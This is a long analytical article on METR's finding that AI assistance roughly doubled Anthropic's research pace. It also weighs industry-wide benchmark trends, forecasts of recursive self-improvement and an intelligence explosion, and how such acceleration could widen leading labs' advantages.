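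METR also found that interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, though it gave little weight to the surveys. Its remaining reasons for crediting AI are in the redacted part of the report. Outsiders can follow the argument that something other than training compute sped up Anthropic's progress, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of how much of the speedup came from AI.

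METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. Progress had accelerated mainly because AI assisted people. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that AI might soon make such contributions alone. A doubling without full automation fits the earlier distinction between research done without people and research that speeds up. It also means that the speedup came before full automation, which many forecasts treat as its cause.

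METR also saw no evidence that Anthropic would run seriously short of new algorithmic ideas, training compute, experimental compute or data in the next 12 months. Its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Mowshowitz reads the finding as a sign that there is no clear obstacle to further acceleration. That is a stronger claim than METR's, because METR thought it might have missed something important.

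### Redactions, interests and a narrow measure

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but said the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. Brinsa objects that the public received METR's conclusions without the evidence for them.

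Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions the same day. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat prints, he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought the decision was right but was still weighing it. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

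McCandlish's argument has some force, because a description of exactly which tasks AI speeds up, and by how much, would help a competitor decide where to use AI. But the argument applies less well to a single figure for how much faster algorithms were improving. Publishing that figure would reveal less than an account of the methods behind it, and would let outsiders test the central claim.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time later in November. Evidence of fast progress could attract investors, so the company had a financial interest in the result. McCandlish said that the work with METR had begun earlier in the year and that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, which partly addresses this concern. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyse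 data.

METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety research and making models more capable. That check could have been useful here, since moving chips from safety to capabilities might speed up capabilities progress without any help from AI.

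None of this is a reason to think METR's estimate is too high rather than too low. METR's companion review of the August risk report criticized Anthropic for playing down its speed. ETV Bharat quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

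A more serious problem with inferring a general acceleration is that AECI covers only well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that software or a language model can grade these tasks, and that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up. Companies can also train models most easily on well-specified tasks. If Anthropic began training on many more tasks that resemble benchmarks, its AECI score could rise twice as fast while its models' ability to choose a research project improved at the old pace.

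Benchmarks can also understate progress. The best models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks Anthropic uses, which tends to hide further improvement. METR listed both possibilities and a third, that progress before October 2025 was unusually slow and the later pace only looks fast by comparison.

### The industry-wide index

Epoch AI's index, which compares the best models from all companies, began growing faster in 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) tested this by fitting several types of curve to earlier scores and checking which best predicted scores left out of the fit. Progress would be accelerating if a curve that bends upward predicted them better than a straight line, which represents steady progress. Three of the four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

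Epoch AI attributed the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The acceleration thus came from a new method, at a time when AI still did little of the research, so a faster trend by itself is poor evidence of a feedback loop.

The index has risen at a fairly constant rate since then. In an update with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. If the whole industry had doubled its pace after October 2025, the index should have risen by closer to 30 points.

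The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because one measure tracks Anthropic's models and the other tracks the best score from any company. A company that starts behind the leader can speed up without changing the best score. If the best score rises by 15 points a year and Anthropic's rises by 28, Anthropic gains 13 points on the leader in a year, but the industry's trend doesn't change until Anthropic takes the lead. METR's estimate for all developers, a speedup by a factor of 1.4, is between the doubling at Anthropic and the almost constant trend on Epoch AI's index.

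Unreleased models could explain more of the gap. Epoch AI can score only the models it can access, so its index lags behind the laboratories' internal progress. METR saw scores for three unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that they are code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

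If every model came out six months after training, the public index would show the acceleration six months late. Only a growing delay between training and release would hide it for longer. Suppose internal scores rise by 28 points a year, and the delay lengthens from two months to eight over that year. The public then sees only six months of internal progress in 12 months, and the index rises by 14 points, the same as the old pace. If companies hold back models for longer because of safety concerns, the public trend could look steady while internal progress accelerates.

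However, unreleased models do not seem to be the whole explanation. Adding the newest ones raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9, and 1.7 is already well above the industry trend. They are mainly useful for distinguishing a jump from a faster trend. Mowshowitz notes that public scores alone could support the explanation that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large step, with progress at the same rate before and after it. Three more models on the steeper line make that explanation less plausible.

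That ambiguity was central to the debate in spring 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Claude Mythos Preview was about on trend on Epoch AI's index, but that on Anthropic's index it represented six months of progress in two months. He guessed that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agent tasks. A reader pointed out that both results used the same underlying Anthropic scores, which Ramez Naam had converted to Epoch AI's scale to compare Anthropic's model with those of OpenAI and Google. The results therefore differed partly because one compared the model with Anthropic's own earlier models and the other compared it with the industry.

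Todd considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that help a model with many agent tasks at once, and more productive researchers. He thought chance and compute were the most plausible. Later models' scores weaken the case for chance, and METR's finding weakens the case for compute. General skills remain a possible explanation. They would make scores on agent tasks rise faster even if research did not speed up, so they could produce part of the pattern that METR attributes to AI assistance.

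In September 2026, Naam argued in *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* that the evidence did not yet show an intelligence explosion. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even as scores on other tests rose. Chan and colleagues similarly report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people could solve in hours or days. Naam wrote before METR published its scores for unreleased models, but those scores do not undercut his argument about research tasks, because AECI does not measure those tasks separately.

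METR returned to public models on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes the abilities relevant to AI research as improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

### Other signs of a speedup

Revenue is a way to check whether progress has sped up without relying on benchmarks. Todd found that combined revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This apparent acceleration could have arisen without any company speeding up. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising and pulling up the combined rate.

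Suppose one company has revenue of 90 that grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. The combined growth rate levels off once that company accounts for nearly all the revenue.

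The price of computing power may be a better sign. Todd reported that it had usually fallen by about 30 per cent a year but rose by 30 per cent in the four months before he wrote. If better algorithms let each chip do more valuable work, companies should be willing to pay more to rent one. But a sudden rise in demand for coding agents would also raise the price, so it cannot show whether AI research has sped up.

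### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she concludes that a doubling would mean AI is making individual researchers about ten times as productive. Her argument has three steps.

Overall progress comes from compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to supply the entire increase needed to double the overall pace. If each previously contributed half, the total goes from 0.5 + 0.5 to 0.5 + 1.5, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If compute contributed only a third, algorithms have to progress 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speedup is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

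Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that research output depends equally on labour and experimental compute, in a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on its old path, doubling output requires about four times the labour and tripling it requires about nine times, because output is proportional to the square root of labour.

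A laboratory that makes two years' worth of discoveries in one year also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and needs still more labour to keep up the pace on the harder problems that remain. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten, but stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower.

She notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement adds little support, since METR itself considered those reports very weak evidence. The assumption about experiments matters more. If chips and researchers are strict complements, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, even a thousandfold increase in labour would not triple algorithmic progress. A doubling due mainly to AI would therefore be evidence that experimental compute does not yet tightly limit progress. Alternatively, Anthropic may have increased experimental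 compute faster than before, so its researchers needed less help from AI to get the same result.

Estimates from the spring make it harder to accept a tenfold uplift for the whole period. Todd cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who then put the gain in labour productivity at about 1.6-fold, enough to speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold productivity gain would not double the pace of progress. If those figures were right, AI did not help enough to double progress in the first half of the year that METR measured. Either the spring estimates were too low, or other causes produced much of the early speedup and AI became the main cause later. METR's account of late 2025 supports the second explanation, but the evidence for that shift is among the material that Anthropic redacted.

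### Whether the acceleration will compound

A doubled pace of progress could hold steady for years, or it could keep doubling. Most forecasts of a transition within a year or two require something like continued doubling. Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves. Her naive extrapolation, which assumes that this acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

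A doubling of the pace can lead to a date this close if one assumes that further doublings will follow. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. If the pace doubled again after each such step, the next step would take six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and infinitely many steps would fit into a single year. If the pace instead stayed at double the old one, each further step would take a year.

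Ord's objection about generation times applies to the compounding version. If each doubling needs a new model and training takes at least three months, the time between doublings cannot keep shrinking. Anthropic would make two years' worth of progress every three months, or eight years' worth a year. Growth would not become infinite, but society would still have very little time to adapt. Anthropic finished three training runs between July and October, so new models can arrive more often than once every three months. Those runs probably overlapped, however, and a run that starts before the previous one ends cannot make full use of discoveries made with the previous model.

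METR's data cover only one change of pace, so they cannot show whether it was a single step or the first in a series of doublings. Anthropic's index previously rose 15 points a year. If the pace stays doubled, the index would rise about 30 points by October 2027. If the pace doubled again, it would rise about 60, provided benchmarks could still measure such a change. METR says only that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, given that it saw no clear bottleneck.

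### Who expects a transition, and why

In May 2026, six months before METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecast when an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement. According to The Decoder, he put the probability at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. *When AI builds itself*, which he and Favaro published a month later, reported that models' time horizons, the length of task they could complete, were doubling about every four months. If this continued, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

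OpenAI has also given a date, but as a target rather than a forecast. The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards building, by March 2028, an AI researcher that could advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). OpenAI has already reached its earlier target of a research intern, which is some evidence that its schedule is realistic. But it defined both goals itself, and the intern still needed frequent help, so a system announced in March 2028 might fall well short of Clark's.

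The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, models the link between coding ability, research speed and further progress. In spring 2026, Todd ran the group's default model with the median assumptions of its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. The run started with AI making overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, and it projected a takeoff roughly two years later, around spring 2028. Mowshowitz judges that METR's doubling is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and Cotra thinks a naive reading of it implies a much earlier date than the group had projected.

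*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan et al., September 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, a much higher threshold than METR's doubling. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark.

Their mechanism is the growing AI workforce that Eth and Davidson described. Once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer would have enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. With full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply this workforce a hundredfold in months or years. A similar expansion of the American research workforce took seven decades.

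To make the effect plausible, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if today's laboratories had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked a tenth as fast. Progress would probably slow dramatically. The comparison is persuasive about losing researchers, but it is weaker evidence that adding them would speed progress up, because a laboratory that already has enough people to keep its chips busy would still suffer badly if nine in ten left.

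The paper also reports that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. A rough version of the calculation uses a project of 500 working hours, about three months for one person, and starts from the best horizons of early 2026. The table compares the recent doubling time of about four months with the seven months that METR had estimated for the longer period before. These figures illustrate how the result changes with the assumptions and are not forecasts.

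| Success rate | Horizon in early 2026 | 500 hours, doubling every four months | 500 hours, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 12 hours | Late 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 80 per cent | 1.5 hours | Late 2028 | Early 2031 |

Mid-2028 falls within this range, but if growth returns to its earlier pace, a laboratory that needs reliable results would wait more than two years longer. All four dates rest on the assumption that success on well-specified tests carries over to real projects. The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, in which specialists rejected the agents' research, give reason to doubt that it carries over fully.

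A different extrapolation uses the share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads". Mowshowitz quotes Todd's estimate that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly bring it near full automation by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues give the share as 1 per cent in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August, and the projected dates depend on the curve drawn through those two points. A straight line reaches half of the work in about January 2027 and all of it in about November 2027. An S-shaped curve reaches half in about October 2026 and 90 per cent around the start of 2027. Two points are too few to tell which curve is right, and neither calculation allows for a last group of tasks that are much harder for AI.

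These forecasts are only partly independent. Clark is one of the 22 authors, as are Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whose models support the case for an explosion. Several of the calculations start from the same METR horizons or from Anthropic's own figures. If those measures exaggerate what models can do in practice, those calculations will all err in the same direction.

METR's report changed some minds. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly because he had already expected something similar. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. These reactions are some evidence, because METR's researchers had not predicted their own result.

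### Who expects slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), obtained much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute used a demanding definition, under which AGI had to outperform the professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

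Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from this definition. AI could take over research at AI companies years before it surpassed the best lawyers, teachers and managers. If acceleration stayed limited to AI research, both Clark and the panel could be right. Their forecasts would conflict if automated AI research quickly led to systems that could learn those other jobs, as Chan and colleagues think possible. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's report. It has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

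In September 2026, Alliancy quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, forecasts that assume companies need only continue with present designs are wrong. A transition could still happen if language models helped discover a better design, and Chan and colleagues count entirely new approaches among the software advances that automated research might produce. The question is then whether language models can contribute to the kind of research that would replace them. METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions alone, so LeCun could still be right.

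In September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He may well be right, but a system does not have to be AGI to speed up research. The acceleration in Anthropic's research, if METR measured it correctly, came from models that still needed people to choose the problems and supervise the work.

Other sceptics expect current methods to keep working, but at a slower pace. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. A company that spends 1 per cent of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold while raising its total compute by only about half.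 After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the budget, so the gains from scaling it up come more slowly. The paper's median forecast for AGI was still only three years away.

Ord also expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as he wrote in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. METR had access to Anthropic's compute figures for both reinforcement learning and pretraining, and saw no convincing sign that such a limit would take effect within 12 months. This is evidence against a slowdown at Anthropic before late 2027, though METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. The finding doesn't cover the period after that, when a company that had used up the cheap increases in compute would have to rely on new chips or on algorithms that AI helps to find.

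## Which laboratories a transition would favour

If AI progress continues at a steady pace, a laboratory three months ahead of its rivals keeps roughly the same advantage. If progress keeps accelerating, the advantage from a three-month lead grows. Acceleration would therefore favour whichever laboratory leads when it begins, unless a rival can copy the leader's work or do research faster. The public evidence does not show which laboratory that would be. Anthropic has the best-documented speedup, Google has its own chips and a large income from advertising, and outsiders know only part of what any company uses internally.

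### What a three-month lead is worth

Ord writes the yearly rate of progress as k × A^r, where A is AI capability and k covers everything else that affects the speed of research, such as chips and staff. The exponent r corresponds to the total elasticity in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so the growth rate rises if r is above one and falls if it is below.

Two hypothetical laboratories are identical except that the second starts three months after the first. Each begins with a capability of 1, and k is 1 per year. If r is 1, both grow at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, and the leader is always 1.28 times as capable as the follower because each grows by that factor every three months. If r is 1.5, a laboratory's capability t years after its start is 1 ÷ (1 − t/2)², and it grows by a larger factor in each three months than in the previous three.

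| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability, r = 1.5 | Follower's capability, r = 1.5 | Ratio, r = 1.5 | Ratio, r = 1 | Ratio, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.31 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| 18 | 16 | 7.1 | 2.25 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| 21 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 1.28 | 1.15 |

The follower is three months behind the leader in every row. At first the three kinds of growth look almost the same, so observers could not tell early on from the size of the gap which kind was under way. By month 21, the leader is four times as capable as the follower under accelerating growth, but only 15 per cent more capable under fading growth.

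If capability here means algorithmic efficiency, the ratios convert to points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at about 4.5 points per doubling. A ratio of 1.28 is then 1.6 points, a little more than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, and a ratio of 4 is nine points.

The formula for r = 1.5 makes the leader infinitely capable at month 24, which is impossible. Ord's minimum generation time would stop the ratio from growing long before then. If growth could never exceed sixteenfold a year, for example, the ratio would settle at 2, because a laboratory growing at that rate would double its capability every three months. Even so, Ord counts a wider gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind as one of the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome, and therefore concentrated power, more likely.

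The example assumes that both laboratories have the same research speed. If the follower has more chips and a k of 1.2 instead of 1, it catches up with the leader at month 18 under either kind of growth. Three months later, it is 5 per cent ahead if growth is exponential and 56 per cent ahead if r is 1.5. Accelerating growth therefore magnifies the advantage of whichever laboratory is ahead, but it does not protect a slower laboratory that started early.

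The calculation also assumes that the two laboratories never learn from each other, train on each other's outputs or hire each other's staff. Neither uses its lead to earn money for more chips, and neither pauses, although the calculation would show part of what a laboratory would lose by pausing alone. Some of these omissions make the leader look too weak and others make it look too strong.

### What sets a laboratory's position

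In Ord's equation, a laboratory's position depends on its current capability and on how quickly it can turn that capability into better models. Its best internal model determines its current capability, because researchers use the strongest system they have, whether or not customers can buy it. In *Sundar Pichai*, an October 2026 interview by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet argued that one reason to stay at the frontier is that frontier models "will be better at developing the next set of models".

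Research speed depends partly on how much computing power a laboratory has left after serving customers, so its total number of chips is a poor guide. Suppose one laboratory has 1,000 chips and uses 800 to serve customers, while another has 500 and uses 200 for customers. The second has half as many chips but 300 left for research, compared with 200 at the first. It must divide those 300 between training, experiments and running AI researchers.

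Google faces this choice on a large scale. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that the company could use the computing power for frontier AI. Google also could not meet the full demand for its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon. Customers put almost 25 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) through it in its first 72 hours, about three times as many as for Gemini 3.0.

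The division of chips within a research team can change too. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, quotes Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement at Google DeepMind. Jain says the self-improvement loop speeds up when the team that refines a model after its main training asks for a quota of Argon's time instead of raw chips. Such a request means the team expects more from an hour of AI labour than from the same computing power used for another experiment.

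Staff judgement determines how all this computing power is used. If two laboratories each test ten ideas a week, and a fifth of the first's ideas work compared with a tenth of the second's, the first makes twice as many improvements with the same chips and agents. This advantage lasts as long as people choose the experiments, as they still do at the three companies that have described their research in detail.

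Management can also direct that judgement towards or away from self-improvement. A Reuters report published on CTech describes a reorganisation at Google DeepMind and a push by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin to improve the company's coding models. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had pursued a wide range of research, and Reuters reported that he had resisted some projects that could have strengthened Alphabet's competitive position. His allies deny that he neglected the business. A wide research programme may find the next major design, but current models contribute most to AI research through their coding.

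Private data matter because a laboratory's records of its own work show what failed as well as what succeeded. Google DeepMind has described a system called Dream-RSI that uses such records. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, it builds simulators from the histories of agents' earlier searches, then tries thousands of search strategies in them without repeating the expensive experiments. If this works well, a laboratory with ten years of recorded experiments has an advantage that a newcomer cannot match by buying chips. However, the simulators may be least reliable for ideas unlike anything in the records, and those ideas could be the most valuable.

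Revenue pays for the next round of chips. Alphabet's revenue reached about $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 25 per cent in a year, and The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reports that the cloud business brought in $30.7 billion of that, about double the year before. But ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reports capital spending of $51.4 billion for the quarter, which left Alphabet with free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, meaning that it spent more on operations and investment than it took in.

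A lead also depends on security. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fit into files that a thief could copy. Theft might erase a year's lead in models in a day, although the laboratory would keep its chips, staff and unfinished work. Secrecy about methods also matters, and Anthropic gave it as one reason for redacting METR's account of what had sped up the company's research.

### Why a public ranking can mislead

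In July 2026, investors worried that Google was falling behind. The Straits Times' *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race* reported that its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was delayed and that the company was weak in coding. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, conceded this weakness in coding. According to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"*, he said the next generation of frontier models would have to start from a much larger base model, and Google had begun training one.

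That model was Argon, which Google opened to the public in mid-October. Kantrowitz says it beat the public models of OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks in coding, mathematics, science and office work. By the end of the month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had ranked a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, as the most intelligent so far, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*.

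Google was already training the larger model when investors were most worried, but they could not see it. Its research position had not gone from weak to dominant in three months. A ranking of released models shows what companies could build some months earlier and chose to sell.

The delay between finishing a model and releasing it can even put the wrong company first in public rankings. Suppose laboratory P releases every model immediately, and its best one scores 160 on some index. Laboratory Q improves by 30 points a year but releases each model four months after finishing it. If Q's best public model scores 158, P leads the public ranking by two points, but Q's best internal model scores about 168, eight points more than P's.

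Companies have such unreleased models, including the three at Anthropic whose scores METR saw. Brin suggested that Google has them too when he said in the company's video about Argon that its developers would be a couple of models further on by the time anyone watched it, ixbt reports.

A laboratory that keeps a model internal prevents rivals from studying its answers or training on them, and can use the chips that would have served customers to run AI researchers instead. It also gains time for safety tests and may avoid giving the public a dangerous tool. Google was putting Carbon through voluntary tests recommended by the American government, and planned to give it to selected cybersecurity experts first.

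A company that withholds a model also earns nothing from customers for it and does not learn how it fails when outsiders use it. Investors may lose patience. Alphabet's share price fell by about 9 per cent between late April and late July, partly because of the delays to Gemini. A laboratory that needs outside money to buy chips can therefore withhold less than one that pays for them from another business. Companies would have more reason to withhold models if research by AI became worth more to them than the fees customers pay for the same computing power. To outsiders, a company that did this could appear to have stopped making progress.

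### Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Google's leaders spoke more openly about self-improvement in October 2026 than before. In the video about Argon, Brin said that Google was starting down the path of recursive self-improvement and that its researchers and models were working side by side on the next version. He was describing AI that helps people develop its successor rather than AI that does so alone. Jawa Pos' *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026) takes his remarks from a Business Insider report.

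Pichai was more cautious in his interview with Kantrowitz. He confirmed that such loops had contributed to Argon, but said they ran alongside human researchers in various parts of model development. He also said Google was "pretty far from the end state of RSI". On Alphabet's earnings call later that month, Search Engine Journal reports, he told investors to expect twelve months of "continued acceleration because of RSI".

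Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon, which ixbt summarises, found no meaningful acceleration of AI research as a whole and rated the risk of one as low for now. The finding rests largely on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. Argon solved only about half of the tasks in an internal test, and people were still needed to choose directions, design experiments and work out why a training run had gone wrong.

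The report also gives figures that resemble Anthropic's.

| Measure | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | More than 80 per cent of merged code (May 2026) | More than 75 per cent of production code (October 2026) |
| Work that AI does with little help | Claude "leads" 26 per cent of research and development (August 2026) | Agents handle 11.9 per cent of code changes from start to finish (September 2026), up from 7.5 per cent in April |
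| Change in the pace of progress | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | 1.3 times as fast since April 2026, not statistically significant |

The two companies are almost level on the first measure, although METR found a large acceleration at Anthropic and Google found none at DeepMind. This supports the earlier argument that the share of code written by AI does not measure AI's contribution to progress. The figures in the second row are not directly comparable, because one covers tasks that AI leads under supervision and the other covers code changes that AI completes without anyone having to edit them.

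The last row comes from an internal index of 92 tests, which rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April and by 0.118 after. A doubling would have meant about 0.18. The later period covers only about half a year, so the difference could be due to chance, but a real speedup could also go undetected. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power, not to AI doing research.

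Brin's statement and the safety report are compatible if AI now helps at many points without yet making the whole process faster. The claim to investors is harder to reconcile with the report, since "continued" implies that self-improvement has already been accelerating Google's progress. Pichai may have meant ordinary programming. The Free Press Journal reports him as saying that teams working on Chrome, advertising and search, which do not develop AI models, had shipped 35 per cent more code with 30 per cent fewer errors by using Argon. A company also has reason to sound confident on an earnings call.

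Anthropic therefore has stronger evidence of acceleration, and that evidence comes from outside reviewers. But a faster pace is not enough to make Anthropic the leader, as the example of the two laboratories shows. Which company leads also depends on where each started and how long the difference in pace lasts.

OpenAI has published evidence about how it uses AI, but this evidence does not give a figure for the pace of progress. GPT-6 Astra's top score on Epoch AI's index in September and the surge in compute for internal coding models show that OpenAI has a strong model and is moving a great deal of computing power into AI labour, but they do not show how much it gains from doing so.

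According to Playtech, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind suggested on a September podcast that all the leading laboratories were seeing the same feedback loop. If so, having a loop gives none of them an advantage over the others, and the outcome depends on which laboratory's loop is stronger.

Which laboratories benefit may also depend on which loop matters most. If better software can sustain acceleration on existing chips, the best internal model and tools for AI researchers would matter most, and a company could pull ahead within months. If the slower loops through chips and revenue matter more, Google is better placed, since it designs its own chips and sells computing systems to others. Playtech describes how Google has used AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, in hardware design, data-centre scheduling and model training. One improvement made a frequent calculation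 23 per cent faster, but cut the training time of a Gemini model by only about 1 per cent.

Alphabet could also benefit from a rival's success, because it owns shares in Anthropic and in SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. ABC Color reports that Alphabet's share portfolio lost $8.7 billion in the third quarter, a loss that the broadcaster CNBC linked to those two holdings.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

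The evidence on the other developers is more about their products than their research. In his October interview with Pichai, Kantrowitz suggested that Meta had built its Muse assistant with good models rather than the best ones. If that is right, Meta could earn a lot from AI while having weaker AI researchers than its rivals. At the end of October, the search consultant Marie Haynes wrote in Search Engine Journal that Muse was taking off and that xAI's sister company X had an agent called Grokbot, while Google seemed to be behind in such products.

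Popular agents can help a laboratory's research indirectly, because they bring in money and their failures show what to train next. But running a popular agent may leave a company with fewer chips for experiments. Product success therefore does not show how much a transition would favour Meta or xAI relative to other laboratories.

The Straits Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and many Chinese developers had sped up their releases. Frequent releases are weak evidence of fast progress, since 12 models a year that each improve by one point give the same total gain as four that each improve by three. Google, for example, was planning new models almost monthly while investors thought it was losing ground.

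Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese AI companies divide their computing power in much the same way as OpenAI did in 2024, with most of it going to experiments. This suggests that they run substantial research programmes rather than merely copying finished models. The estimate doesn't show how much computing power they have in total, or how much of it runs AI systems that do research.

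### What shrinks a lead

A laboratory that learns of a rival's discovery can skip the failed experiments that led to it. Suppose a company tries 50 designs before one works. A rival that learns which one worked needs to test only that design, and even a rumour that some design of that kind works would help it narrow its search. The same is true of discoveries made by AI, so a laboratory could gain from its AI researchers only for as long as it kept their results secret.

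People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Richard Socher and seven others founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that aims to build AI that improves itself through open-ended experiments. In *Recursive Superintelligence*, GV, Alphabet's venture-capital arm and one of the company's investors, describes a team with experience at Google DeepMind and in OpenAI's early work on agents. Four of the company's employees helped write the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. The Japanese company Sakana AI developed that system with the University of British Columbia, so two companies can now build on the same research.

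Money limits what such a newcomer can do with its knowledge. Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million in its early funding. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about that much every 28 hours, although much of it was for cloud customers.

Rivals can also copy a model without seeing its code. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another company's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. It works only with models the developer can query, and it mainly helps developers who are far behind.

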